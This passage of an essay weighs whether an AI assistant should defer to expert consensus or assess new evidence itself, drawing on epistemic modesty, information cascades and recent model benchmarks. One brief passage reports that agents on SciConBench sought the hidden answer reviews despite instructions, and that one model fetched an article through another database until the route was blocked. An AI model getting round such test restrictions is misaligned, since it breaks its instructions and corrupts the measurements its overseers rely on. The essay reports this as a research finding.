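They differ when the adviser has evidence the experts lack, and the averaging formula fails in that case too. Bokros describes an amateur detective who finds a clue the police have missed. The chief inspector knows far more about the case and suspects someone else. Ideally the amateur would believe what the inspector would conclude *after seeing the clue*. But he may be unable to work that out, because a clue that seems to point to one suspect may mean something different given the police's other evidence. An assistant that has found the preprint but doesn't know whether the food agency has read it is in much the same position.

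Lackey raises a further problem about what an adviser may say, rather than what it should believe. An oncologist who has seen none of the test results tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying only on a competent colleague's one-line diagnosis. Lackey accepts that the oncologist may know the diagnosis is true, but thinks she shouldn't simply assert it, because she can't answer the patient's questions. An assistant that repeats the agency's sentence has the same difficulty when the user asks whether the agency considered the new study. So even an assistant that is right to defer needs to know the experts' reasons.

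### Strong epistemic modesty

In his essay *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Gregory Lewis, a researcher on global catastrophic biological risks, argues for a more demanding kind of deference. He argues that in virtually all cases, people should base their confidence in a claim on the balance of opinion among those at least as well placed to judge it (their *epistemic peers* and superiors), and give their own conviction no more weight than that of any other peer.

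Lewis's main reason is symmetry. Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges of trees, and have told each other everything they noticed about this one. Adam is 80% confident that it is an oak, and Beatrice 40%. An onlooker who knows only this has no reason to favour either, and should say 60%. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too, since the right answer doesn't depend on which person you are. If Adam then moves back towards 80% because the leaves still look like oak leaves to him, he counts the leaves twice, since he already used them to reach his original 80%.

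The wisdom of crowds is another reason to defer to experts. When many people guess the number of sweets in a jar, their average is usually closer than almost any single guess. In Lewis's simple model, averaging 100 guesses cuts the expected error by a factor of ten, but only if the guesses are independent. If the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.2, averaging 100 of their guesses still cuts the error, but only by a factor of about 2.2.

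Lewis compares a layperson's brain to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock, and argues that anyone who can read the clock should ignore the sundial. He is especially sceptical of people who think one simple argument refutes a profession's view. Introductory economics seems to show that a minimum wage must reduce employment, yet a poll of 38 leading US economists, who presumably know that argument, found them fairly evenly split on whether it would make work harder to find for low-skilled workers. An assistant should be equally suspicious of its own reasoning if it rejects toxicologists' considered view because people who eat the additive also eat salty food, since any toxicologist would think of that objection.

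People also dismiss experts as biased. Lewis replies that these critics must then show why they are better than the experts. An industry may influence toxicologists, but it may also have influenced the web pages from which an assistant learned about additives, and the toxicologists still know more than the assistant.

Choosing whom to count as an expert is a harder problem for modesty. Lewis gives the example of someone in the early 1940s asking whether a bomb vastly more powerful than existing ones was possible. Specialists in explosives would probably have said no, and physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. To choose between them, one must already know that the question is about physics. The content of an argument can also show that someone is a poor judge. If a toxicologist says the additive must be safe because it comes from a plant, an assistant should trust that toxicologist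 less, but it needs its own knowledge of toxicology to do so.

Lewis concedes that identifying the right experts starts to look like judging the question itself, and that modesty then works less well. He suggests looking at which way opinion moves when two groups of experts talk to each other, or at what a third party with access to both groups decided. These clues take time to appear, so they help little with a three-week-old preprint.

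Modesty may also undermine itself. Most philosophers who study disagreement reject views as strong as Lewis's, so a modest person should apparently defer to them and stop being so modest. Lewis answers that many of these philosophers may be defending a right to hold firm, not claiming that holding firm makes anyone more accurate. He also notes that other theories run into trouble when applied to themselves. He finally exempts modesty from its own rule, which he admits is inelegant. The exemption is a weakness in the theory, but the accuracy argument for deferring to toxicologists about chemicals does not depend on a theory that covers every belief.

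A practical objection to modesty is that it is slow, because a modest person waits for experts to change their minds. Lewis accepts the delay, arguing that mavericks are wrong more often than right, and that even the best contrarians he knows of do better than chance but still lose most of their bets. This supports deference as a way of being right most often, but it doesn't account for some mistakes doing more harm than others. A late warning about a poison may be worse than several needless warnings about harmless foods.

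If everyone deferred to experts, nobody would discover anything, so Lewis separates how likely a claim seems "by my lights" from how likely it is "all things considered". A scientist can then pursue a theory that seems right to her while accepting that the majority is probably correct. Lewis thinks the personal estimate is usually the more helpful one to publish. If Beatrice averages her own estimate with Adam's 80% and announces 60%, anyone who then averages the two announced figures counts Adam's estimate one and a half times. The separate-reporting policy avoids this double counting because the assistant reports its own assessment separately from the experts'.

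### When the adviser is a model

Symmetry gives a popular assistant no extra authority, because its opinion on the additive is still roughly one opinion even if 200,000 people hear it. If journalists and junior researchers absorb that opinion, and the assistant later treats their articles as evidence of what informed people think, it will be deferring partly to its own earlier opinion.

However, a developer can put thousands of settled questions to the model and count how often it was right when it disagreed with experts. Human advisers can rarely do this. The count would replace the guess in premise 2 with a measurement, although a good record on settled questions may not carry over to new ones.

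Training a model to defer also risks having it adopt experts' mistakes along with their knowledge. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 small and mid-sized open models on exam questions followed by a line saying which answer some person favoured, without giving reasons. The models generally followed people of higher rank more. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 got 54.3% of one set of medical questions right unaided. Its score rose by 38.1 points when a board-certified physician endorsed the right answer and fell by 35.6 points when the physician endorsed a wrong one. A first-year medical student's endorsement of a wrong answer lowered it by only 1.9 points. Following the physician wasn't necessarily unreasonable, since physicians are usually right about medicine, but the paper also found that deferring could make a model more confident in the wrong answers.

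Most philosophical work on deference and AI concerns the reverse direction, in which people defer to the machine. Lange's paper asks when they should. He accepts that some AI systems may qualify as epistemic authorities, but rejects the idea that their outputs should replace a user's own reasons. Users may assume that a system with a good record has already considered everything they know, and many systems give no reasons that a user could check. He proposes a total evidence view. The user defers to a reliable system by default, but withholds or revisits that deference in four situations:

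- the question falls outside the field in which someone has validated the system;
- evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange's conditions apply fairly well to an assistant deferring to experts, though he did not write them for that case. The last condition describes the preprint. His worry about unexplained outputs applies less to a scientific review, which gives its reasons, than to a bare official statement.

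*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than people who engaged with the reasoning. If a user defers to an assistant, and the assistant defers to an agency that never read the relevant study, none of them has weighed the evidence.

### Where models overtake the experts

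Premise 1 also has to be rechecked as models improve. In a footnote, Lange cites a 2024 survey for the view that AI still struggled with competition-level mathematics. Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof on 24 November 2026 that the number of arithmetic steps needed to multiply two large grids of numbers, each with *n* rows and *n* columns, grows as *n* to the power 9/4. Decades of work had lowered the power from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the final answer to be 2. OpenAI had published a method that reaches 9/4 in October, and outside researchers have since proved independently that it works. An assistant that deferred to the researchers who expected 2 would have repeated their mistake.

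This is weak evidence about food additives. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, partly by computer, so they don't need to know whether the model is generally a better judge than they are. There is no similar check for conclusions drawn from a survey of what several thousand people ate. A model can outperform experts where answers are easy to verify and still be worse at interpreting messy data, so a developer has to establish premise 1 separately for each field.

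### What the argument needs

The case for deferring to experts is strong when five conditions all hold. They hold for human-caused global warming, but most of them fail or remain uncertain for the additive after three weeks.

| Condition | Human-caused warming | The additive after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Experts have examined the question and reached a view | Yes | Hardly any have |
| They have considered the evidence that the assistant has | Yes, in all but rare cases | Perhaps not |
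| They judge such questions better than the assistant does | Very likely | Probably, once they have read the study |
| The assistant cannot pick out their mistakes well enough to gain by overruling them | Very likely | They have reached no verdict to overrule |
| The assistant can identify the right experts without first answering the question | Yes | Partly, since the question involves kidneys, diet and statistics |

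Grundmann's defence of preemption relies on the condition that an expert has typically considered all the relevant evidence, including whatever a layperson has. When a risk is new, an assistant with a search tool may have read a study that most experts have not. The food agency's statement doesn't solve this problem, because the track-record argument supports adopting the view of people who have judged the question, and the agency may not have done so.

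The assistant is no better at reading kidney studies when experts haven't yet given a view. Lewis advises people with new evidence to estimate what the experts would think after seeing it, and to lower that estimate because people tend to overrate their own discoveries. For the additive, the assistant would ask what toxicologists usually conclude from a single dietary study with this weakness. It would have to present the answer as its own forecast, since few toxicologists have yet read the preprint.

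## The case for weighing the evidence directly

Deferring to experts works best when they have already examined a question, and they often haven't examined a new danger. There are three arguments for letting an assistant weigh the evidence itself: expert bodies can be slow or badly motivated, users need reasons they can check, and an adviser that only repeats others adds no information.

### Institutions with little reason to be right

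Expert bodies have sometimes recognised real dangers years late. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that outsiders can partly predict where such failures will happen by asking who gains from correcting a mistake. *Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017), the opening chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, compares the stock market with Japan's central bank. Anyone who notices that a share is too cheap can profit by buying it, which also corrects the price. Thousands of well-paid people compete to do this, so Yudkowsky doesn't expect to beat the market's short-term prices. The Bank of Japan's governors, however, had sole control of the country's money supply and earned no bonus when the economy grew. Outsiders who thought the bank was creating too little money could neither overrule it nor profit from being right, so a mistake could last for years. After reading economists' blogs, Yudkowsky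 concluded that the bank was creating too little money.

In a later chapter, Yudkowsky groups the causes of such failures into three kinds: decision-makers who don't benefit from good decisions, information that some people have and others lack, and arrangements that nobody can improve by changing their own behaviour alone. A food agency may have the first problem. Its officials don't bear the consequences when a late warning leads to illness, but manufacturers would complain to them about a needless warning.

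The Japanese example is weaker than Yudkowsky suggested. He wrote that Japan's economy, adjusted for inflation, had been shrinking and then grew by 2.3% once the Bank of Japan started creating much more money in 2013. Matthew Barnett checked the official figures in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (2023) and found that output had not been falling, apart from the worldwide recession a few years earlier. He also saw no clear change in the trend after 2013. Inflation stayed below the bank's 2% target for years. Barnett concludes only that the episode fails to show that Yudkowsky knew better, not that the bank's old policy was right.

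Prominent economists, including Nobel laureates, had made the same criticism as Yudkowsky. In his *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks contrarian views make most sense in cases like this, where many experts may agree with the critic but bad incentives stop them from acting on what they know. The example is therefore a better reason to distrust official positions than to distrust expert consensus.

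Lewis replies that knowing that institutions fail doesn't help unless one can also tell which are failing now. Suppose 100 of an agency's 1,000 statements are wrong. An assistant looks for bad incentives and finds them behind 80 of the wrong statements, but also behind 360 of the 900 correct ones. The agency is therefore wrong in 80 of the 440 cases where the assistant finds bad incentives, or 18%. That is nearly twice the usual rate, which is worth mentioning to a user but doesn't justify contradicting the agency. Yudkowsky accepts that the method is easy to abuse. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, another chapter of the book, he warns sloppy reasoners that "You will detect inadequacy every time you go looking for it".

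Lewis also separates questions that experts have got wrong from questions they have hardly studied. Public health specialists, for example, know a lot about smoking but usually much less about nicotine on its own. The three-week-old preprint on the food additive is about a question that experts have hardly studied, so an assistant that assesses the preprint isn't overruling them.

An outsider sometimes doesn't need to be confident in an idea to try it. Yudkowsky's wife had severe winter depression. A small lightbox had not helped, but sunlight in Chile had. He found no studies of much brighter indoor lighting, so he spent about $600 and put up 130 bulbs. Her symptoms mostly cleared up that winter, and partly the next, when she used fewer lights. One case can't show that the bulbs were responsible, and Yudkowsky says he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably. But the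 test was cheap, so he only had to think it might work. Cutting down on a food additive is similarly easy to try.

### Reasons a user can check

The agency's sentence, "We know of no evidence of harm", gives a user no reasons to apply to their own case or to new evidence. If the assistant adds that the damage was more common in people who ate the most of the additive, someone who eats it once a month can see that the study has little bearing on their own risk. If it says that salty food could explain the result, a user who later hears of a second study that allowed for salt and still found the damage will know that the main reason for reassurance no longer holds. Stating the reasons also lets a toxicologist who reads the answer point out the assistant's mistakes.

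Most users cannot tell a good reason from a bad one, and models produce both fluently. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, altered reports of real medical trials so that they appeared to test absurd treatments. One model, reading about patients treated with a SIM card, suggested that the term might refer to a flat and possibly absorbable material. Users can easily spot this error because they know what a SIM card is, but an equally bad explanation of a kidney measurement would fool most of them.

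A user can check some of the assistant's reasons without expertise, such as that there is only one study, that no journal has reviewed it, and that the agency's statement doesn't mention it. But it takes a statistician to judge whether the researchers allowed properly for diet, so the assistant should tell the user that they are taking its word for that part.

### How copying stops people learning

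*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how sensible people who learn from one another can all settle on the wrong answer. Its model applies to the additive if people decide one after another whether to avoid it. Beforehand, avoiding it is equally likely to be right or wrong. Each person has one private piece of evidence, called a signal, which points to the right choice 70% of the time. Each person also sees what earlier people chose, but not their signals.

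1. Ann has nobody to copy, so she follows her signal. Suppose it says "avoid".
2. Bob can work out Ann's signal from her choice. If his own signal agrees, he avoids the additive too. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. Carol sees that Ann and Bob both avoided it. Even if her own signal says "eat", theirs outweigh it, though only just: she should be about 57% confident that avoiding is right. She avoids it whatever her signal says.
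4. Dan knows that Carol would have made the same choice either way, so her choice tells him nothing. He is in exactly her position and copies too, as does everyone after him.

This is an *information cascade*, in which people ignore their own evidence because the choices of others outweigh it. If Ann and Bob choose differently, their choices cancel out and Carol has only her own evidence to go on, but a later pair soon agrees and a cascade begins.

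| Number of people who have chosen | In a correct cascade | In a wrong cascade | No cascade yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.5% | 19.5% | 21.0% |
| 4 | 72.0% | 23.6% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 75.3% | 24.7% | under 0.1% |

If each signal is right with probability *p*, the chance that the cascade is eventually correct is

$$\frac{p(p+1)}{2(1-p+p^2)},$$

which is about 75% when *p* is 0.7. The other 25% of the time, nearly everyone makes the wrong choice for good. Yet a majority vote of just 11 people's signals would be right 92% of the time, and with 101 people the figure is above 99.99%. The group has enough information to be almost certain, but nearly all of it stays in people's heads. Once Ann and Bob have both avoided the additive, the odds that they are right are about 3 to 1, and they remain 3 to 1 when 200,000 people have followed.

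An assistant that defers to experts behaves like Carol. Even if it has read the preprint and noticed something important, it gives the same answer it would have given otherwise, so its reading doesn't help anyone who hears the answer.

A later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), compares this with a world where people can see earlier people's signals as well as their choices. There the evidence keeps accumulating and people eventually settle on the right answer. Cascades also tend not to form when people can adjust their choices by small amounts, because even a slight change reveals something about the evidence behind it. An assistant that says the risk is "12%" therefore passes on more information about the evidence than one that says "safe".

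Still, copying is the best choice for each person in the model. It makes late arrivals right 75% of the time instead of 70%, but the people who might have learned from them are worse off. A user who just wants the answer most likely to be right may therefore do well with an assistant that defers, especially if they didn't already know the agency's position. The cascade argument matters more for an assistant with a very large audience, because its answers influence what journalists write and what other people believe.

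### Counting one opinion twice

Unlike the people in the model, real people often don't know when a choice carries no new information. In four experiments, Yousif, Aboody and Keil found that people were as confident in a conclusion when all the reports traced back to one primary source as when the reports had independent sources (*The Illusion of Consensus*, 2019). Researchers at the University of New South Wales replicated the result with articles about a fictional tax policy (*How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?*, UNSW, 2022). Economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*, and Enke and Zimmermann showed that it is common even in very simple settings (cited in *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning*, 2019).

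An assistant that repeats a consensus can therefore make its users' beliefs less accurate. In the earlier invented calculation, someone who had heard about the preprint put the chance of harm at 17%, and the agency's statement properly lowered it to 12%. Suppose this person reads the statement, then asks an assistant, which says there is no evidence of harm. If they take this as a second opinion, they will lower their estimate again, to just under 9%, even though the assistant only repeated what they had already read.

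People can partly correct this mistake. RealKM's *Research explores how we choose what to believe* reports that participants in the Australian research gave more weight to a true consensus than to a false one when they understood that the pollsters behind it had gathered evidence independently. An assistant can help by saying, "This is the agency's view, and I have no separate evidence for it."

### Two estimates and the answer they lead to

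Double counting can also happen when the assistant does weigh the evidence but reports only its final figure, as Beatrice did with the oak tree. If it says only "12%", a user who then sees the agency's statement will again lower the estimate to just under 9%, because they can't tell that the assistant has already taken the statement into account.

The solution is to report both estimates that Lewis distinguishes. The assistant's *own assessment*, based only on the first-order evidence, is 17%. Its *all-things-considered belief*, which also takes the agency's statement into account, is 12%. The 17% is more useful to someone combining several opinions, and the 12% to someone deciding what to eat.

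An assistant's own reading of the evidence can differ greatly from what it believes after considering expert judgment. For the well-studied additive in the earlier example, the assistant could say that it would estimate 20% from the evidence alone, but believes the figure is about 3% because the toxicologists probably know something it doesn't. This answer is open about both its disagreement with the toxicologists and its respect for their judgment.

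This leads to the separate-reporting policy, under which the assistant gives both estimates and says whether experts and officials have examined the new evidence and how much their opinions changed its own estimate. Ideally, it forms its own assessment before looking at anyone else's opinion. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* makes a similar point about groups, which can learn more if some early members don't see what the others chose.

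Reporting the evidence separately also protects users from a verdict that reflects only one side of it. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four recent models 150 claims with mixed evidence and let them answer "conflicting". The models still chose one side between 21% and 48% of the time. With 96% confidence, a panel of three models rejected the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, although the evidence it was given included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. When Xu asked two of the models afresh whether the evidence was two-sided, their answer was yes for about two thirds of the claims on which they had picked a side. A model that had to describe the evidence before giving a verdict might have told the user about the patients with lung disease.

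For the additive, a full answer under this policy could read:

> I found no review of this question, and no published opinion on the new study from a kidney specialist or toxicologist. The food agency says it knows of no evidence of harm, but its statement doesn't mention the study, so I can't tell whether anyone there has read it. The only evidence is that one study of several thousand adults, which no journal has reviewed yet. Early signs of kidney damage were more common in people who ate the most of the additive, but those people probably also ate more salty processed food, and the researchers couldn't separate the two. Going by the evidence alone, I'd put the chance that the additive harms kidneys at about one in six. The agency's statement lowers that slightly, to about one in eight. I'd go much lower if the agency reviewed the study and explained what was wrong with it, and higher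 if a second study found the same link after allowing for salt. You probably don't need to stop eating the additive, but there's little downside to cutting down. If you already have kidney disease, I'd cut down now and ask your doctor.

The figures are invented. An assistant with no good basis for a number should use words or a wide range. On a settled question such as human-caused global warming, experts and the evidence support the same conclusion, so a sentence or two is enough.

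### Objections to separate reporting

Publishing the assistant's own view can start a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues call someone whom others consider better informed a "fashion leader", and even a tiny advantage is enough to make others follow. If an adviser who is right 71% of the time speaks first, everyone whose own information is right 70% of the time should follow, and they will all be right 71% of the time. Without the adviser, most of them would have reached 75%. An adviser heard by everyone therefore has to be right more than about 75% of the time to avoid making this group worse off. According to the Talmud, judges in the ancient Jewish high court voted in reverse order of seniority, and Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that such an order can limit the influence of senior judges. By the same logic, an assistant should describe the evidence before giving its verdict, though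 this only helps users who form their own view before reading the verdict.

Users may also mistake several AI answers for several independent opinions. Copies of one model share its training and therefore its blind spots, so asking the same assistant in five separate conversations mostly measures how much its answers vary. Asking assistants from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. They were right about 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that more accurate models shared more of their mistakes.

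The assistant's own assessment may not be independent of the agency's. Its training text contains years of statements that the additive is safe, and the 17% may already reflect them. If the assistant then lowers the figure because the agency repeats the same view, it counts that view twice. How firmly a model holds a belief can also be a poor guide to the evidence behind it. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) reports that this firmness depends less on how much evidence the model has received than on the form it came in, and that the largest models did no better than the smallest. The order of the evidence also matters for some models, according to *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026). A developer could give the model the same study twice, once with the additive's real name and once with an invented one, and compare the two estimates to see how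 much of the first came from memory. Some of what the model remembers, such as old animal experiments, may still be good evidence.

A user can mislead the assistant by choosing what it reads. If two out of ten equally good studies found a link and the user pastes in only those two, even a flawless reading of them will give the wrong impression. Models may also be far from flawless readers. Mo and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that they mostly accepted the altered trial reports, even when the "treatment" was heroin or mustard gas. When the models were told to be sceptical, swapping in a false treatment made each one answer "uncertain" more often, but by less than 13 percentage points on average. The questions were about what the supplied studies showed, which partly excuses the models, and newer ones may do better. An assistant can protect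 itself by searching for other studies and saying which ones came from the user, but that won't help if it gives in when the user keeps insisting, which is a separate weakness.

Finally, the full answer about the additive is nearly 200 words long, and many people will remember only one sentence of it. Users who remember only the agency's statement end up with roughly what they would have got from an assistant that deferred to the agency, while those who remember only "one in eight" have the assistant's estimate without the reasons for it. Putting the conclusion first would help people who skim, but it would also encourage them to accept it before seeing the evidence. A shorter answer can partly avoid these problems by putting the agency's position, the evidence and the estimate close together: "The food agency knows of no evidence of harm but may not have looked at the new study. That study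 is weak, and I think there's about a one in eight chance that the additive harms kidneys."

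## How well current models judge evidence

An assistant that puts the chance of kidney damage at one in eight is offering its own judgment, which is useful only if it judges evidence well. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested models on several of the skills this requires, including revising a probability as findings arrive and holding a position when a user objects. Most of these tests compare the model's answer with one that experts have already given, which limits what they can show about how well models judge risks that experts haven't examined.

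### Revising a probability

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* reports a test on biological hypotheses, such as the claim that a particular drug raises the activity of a particular gene in one line of cancer cells. An experiment had already settled each hypothesis, but the model saw only results from up to 16 related experiments before giving a probability that the hypothesis was true. The test had 6,000 hypotheses from three areas of biology, half of them true. For 768 of these, the researchers asked for a new probability after every result to measure how much each one changed the model's estimate.

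They expressed each movement as a *weight of evidence*, which compares the odds before and after a finding on a logarithmic scale:

$$w = 10\log_{10}\frac{\text{odds after}}{\text{odds before}}.$$

Decibans measure the weight of evidence. In the earlier invented calculation, the additive preprint multiplied the odds of harm by four, so its weight was 10 log₁₀ 4, or about 6 decibans. The food agency's statement multiplied the odds by two thirds, so its weight was about −1.8 decibans. Weights add up, so together they increased the odds by about 4.3 decibans, enough to raise a probability from 5% to 12%.

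A model's updates are the right size if findings that raise its estimate by 6 decibans go with a 6-deciban rise in the real odds that the hypothesis is true. The researchers summarised this with a slope, which is 1 for a model that updates correctly and below 1 for one that overreacts. Every model overreacted. The lowest slope was 0.13, for a version of the open model Qwen3 that answered without reasoning first, and its updates were about eight times too large. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 overreacted less. If the assistant judging the additive had a slope of 0.5, its 6 decibans should have been 3, and the preprint should have raised its estimate from 5% to about 9.5% instead of 17%.

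The models were better at ranking hypotheses than at assigning them probabilities. Given one true and one false hypothesis at random, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the true one a higher probability about 74% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 about 75%. But the probabilities were so poorly calibrated, mostly because they were too low, that neither model scored significantly better than a forecaster who always says 50%. The test's even split between true and false hypotheses is artificial, and a model that expects most such hypotheses to be false would lose points here even though that expectation might make it more accurate elsewhere. This doesn't explain the overreaction, because the slope doesn't depend on the model's starting belief.

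Models also misjudged which findings were relevant. In the drug experiments, biologists thought results from a different drug with the same mechanism should count for a lot, but all the models gave them too little weight. Claude Opus 5 gave more weight to genome-wide summaries than to specific measurements. An assistant that did the same might give a general statistic about processed food more weight than the kidney measurements in the preprint.

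Training helped. A version of Qwen3 rewarded for accurate probabilities made updates of close to the right size, with a slope of 0.89, and another version ranked a true hypothesis above a false one 82% of the time. When a model trained on two areas of biology was tested on the third, its calibration carried over but its ability to rank hypotheses did not. Developers may therefore be able to teach an assistant to give sensible probabilities across fields, but it has to learn to tell good alarms from bad ones in each field separately. These results support a direct-assessment policy for saying which of two alarms is more credible, but count against giving users a percentage that nobody has checked against past cases.

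### Drawing a conclusion from many studies

Health questions usually require combining dozens of studies that disagree. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) introduces SciConBench, a test built from Cochrane's systematic reviews. An agent, a model that can search and read web pages by itself, gets a review's question and writes a one-paragraph conclusion. The main comparison used 268 reviews published after the knowledge cutoffs of all the models compared.

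To mark the answers, the researchers split the agent's paragraph and the reviewers' conclusion into single facts. *Precision* is the share of the agent's facts that the review supports, with a penalty for any that contradict it. *Recall* is the share of the reviewers' facts that the agent covered. The main score, F1, combines the two and is high only when both are high. The reviewers' own conclusions score 0.95, so that is about the highest score an agent could get.

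The answers are on the web, so an agent that finds the relevant Cochrane review can just copy it. Jung reports in *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* that agents looked for the reviews even when instructed not to. The team therefore built a "clean room", a set of search tools that hides Cochrane's pages and anything newer than the review. They had to keep repairing it. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro recalled a review's identifying number and used it to fetch the article from another database, until the team blocked that route.

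| System | F1 from memory | F1 with open web | F1 in the clean room |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| o3-deep-research | not tested | 0.508 | 0.337 |

Searching hardly helped when the models could not access the review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored almost the same as it did from memory, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro scored lower. Newer models do better. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.411 in the clean room, but no model has yet passed 0.49 there on precision, recall or F1.

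The researchers read 20 logs of agents at work and found mistakes in combining the evidence in 18 of them, but mistakes in searching for or choosing sources in only six. Some agents overstated findings that their sources described as very uncertain, and others invented effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources.

Jung and colleagues also tested products already in use, without the clean room. OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, scored 0.522, while Google's AI Overview scored 0.384 and its AI Mode scored 0.361. Between 51% and 59% of each product's answers contained at least one claim that contradicted the review, even though the review was available online.

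Those percentages make the products look somewhat worse than they are. One wrong detail in a long answer counts the same as a reversed conclusion, and a true fact lowers the precision score if the review doesn't mention it. The marking is also difficult. Two doctors who labelled a sample of the agents' facts agreed on only 69% of them.

The results support deferring to experts when a good recent review exists, since o3-deep-research did much better when it could find the review than when it had to do the reviewers' work. A new risk has no review to find, so the clean-room scores better indicate what an assistant can do. The additive is easier in one respect, because the assistant has to describe one study instead of reconciling dozens. A model mapped which papers support which theory of superconductivity, but that is a different task from judging how strong the combined evidence is.

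### Checking a single claim

Short claims are easier to grade than paragraphs. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* collected 718 short claims from five databases that experts maintain, such as the claim that TOI-2267 d is a planet orbiting the star TOI-2267 B. Models could label each claim supported, refuted or uncertain.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with the databases on molecular biology claims fell from 60.3% to 52.2% when the researchers gave it five abstracts found by a search instead of the single abstract chosen by experts. In both cases, the model tended to call a claim false when it had only failed to find support for it. An assistant that reasons this way would take the food agency's "no evidence of harm" to mean that there is no harm.

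Agents that searched repeatedly did much better. The researchers built one called ProClaim, which keeps a file of the facts it finds, listing each fact's source and whether the fact supports the claim. ProClaim uses the file to choose its next search, and a separate scoring program determines when it has enough evidence. The researchers compared ProClaim with a single search and two general-purpose agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

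| Claims about | Number of claims | One search, five abstracts | Claude Code | Codex | ProClaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals between proteins | 101 | 66% | 83% | 86% | 80% |
| Molecules that bind to cell receptors | 305 | 48% | 74% | 74% | 78% |
| Gene regulation | 125 | 60% | 82% | 79% | 72% |
| States of atomic nuclei | 85 | 13% | 22% | 19% | 52% |
| Planets around other stars | 102 | 36% | 55% | 57% | 66% |

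Over all 718 claims, the scores are about 72% for ProClaim, 68% for each general-purpose agent and 47% for the single search. The last three groups are harder than ordinary questions because the researchers removed claims that a model could answer correctly from memory. A low score can also reflect many "uncertain" answers rather than many wrong ones. On atomic nuclei, Claude Code said "uncertain" 65% of the time and gave the wrong verdict on only about 13% of the claims. For someone asking about a possible danger, an "uncertain" answer is much better than a confident mistake.

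Giving the model the extracted facts worked better than giving it the papers' abstracts or full text. This is good evidence for part of the separate-reporting policy. A written list of findings and their sources can improve the verdict and also let the user check it. For a new risk, the agent would also need to report how much it had searched, because a short list could mean that little evidence exists or that the agent stopped too soon.

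### The pull of the expected answer

A model can reason well about a problem in the abstract and still have trouble with it when it involves real science. Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026), in *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, tested this with a logic puzzle. Several laboratories have repeated some of one another's experiments, but a copying accident has reversed all the results in some laboratories' records, so that increases appear as decreases. If laboratories A and B report the same direction for a shared experiment, either both records are reversed or neither is. If B and C also match, A and C should match too. If they instead report opposite directions, no explanation fits every comparison, so the solver has to find the one that fits the most.

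Each of the 48 test cases had 12 laboratories and 24 constraints of this kind. One answer satisfied 23 constraints, a rival satisfied 22, and the rest satisfied at most 21. The researchers gave the models each case both as bare constraints and as short laboratory reports. In one version of the reports, the rival answer also matched biologists' expectations better. For example, two laboratories might report that a virus-imitating substance lowered an immune signal it should raise, which makes it tempting to conclude that both records are reversed.

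| What the model received | GPT-5.6 Sol found the best answer | Claude Opus 5 found the best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bare constraints | 90% | 96% |
| Reports in which the rival fits expected biology | 65% | 27% |
| Reports in which neither answer fits biology better | 77% | 79% |
| Rival fits biology, with a request to restate the problem formally | 88% | 44% |
| The same, plus a sentence saying that two laboratories ran each experiment | 85% | 92% |

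Claude Opus 5 chose the rival in 71% of cases when the rival matched expected biology and in 2% when it didn't. Adding one sentence about how the experiments were paired roughly doubled Claude's success. GPT-5.6 Sol's results changed much less, and the effects of the biology and the added sentence were small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol had also helped write the descriptions of the experiments, which may have made them easier for it to interpret.

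Claude Opus 5 may not have been making a mistake, since background knowledge is also evidence. The rival satisfied only one fewer constraint and agreed with expected biology in 15 to 21 more of the 44 reports, so a sensible biologist might have chosen it. Zeevi and colleagues accept that following the constraints more closely is not necessarily better science.

But this habit can hide early warnings of a new danger. Early evidence that an approved ingredient is harmful will nearly always be surprising, and a model that treats approved ingredients as safe can easily explain it away. If the assistant gives only its verdict, the user can't tell whether that verdict is based on a flaw in the study or on the model's prior. The assistant should therefore say what the study found before giving its own view of how plausible the finding is, as it would under separate reporting.

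### Arguments, advertisements and insistent users

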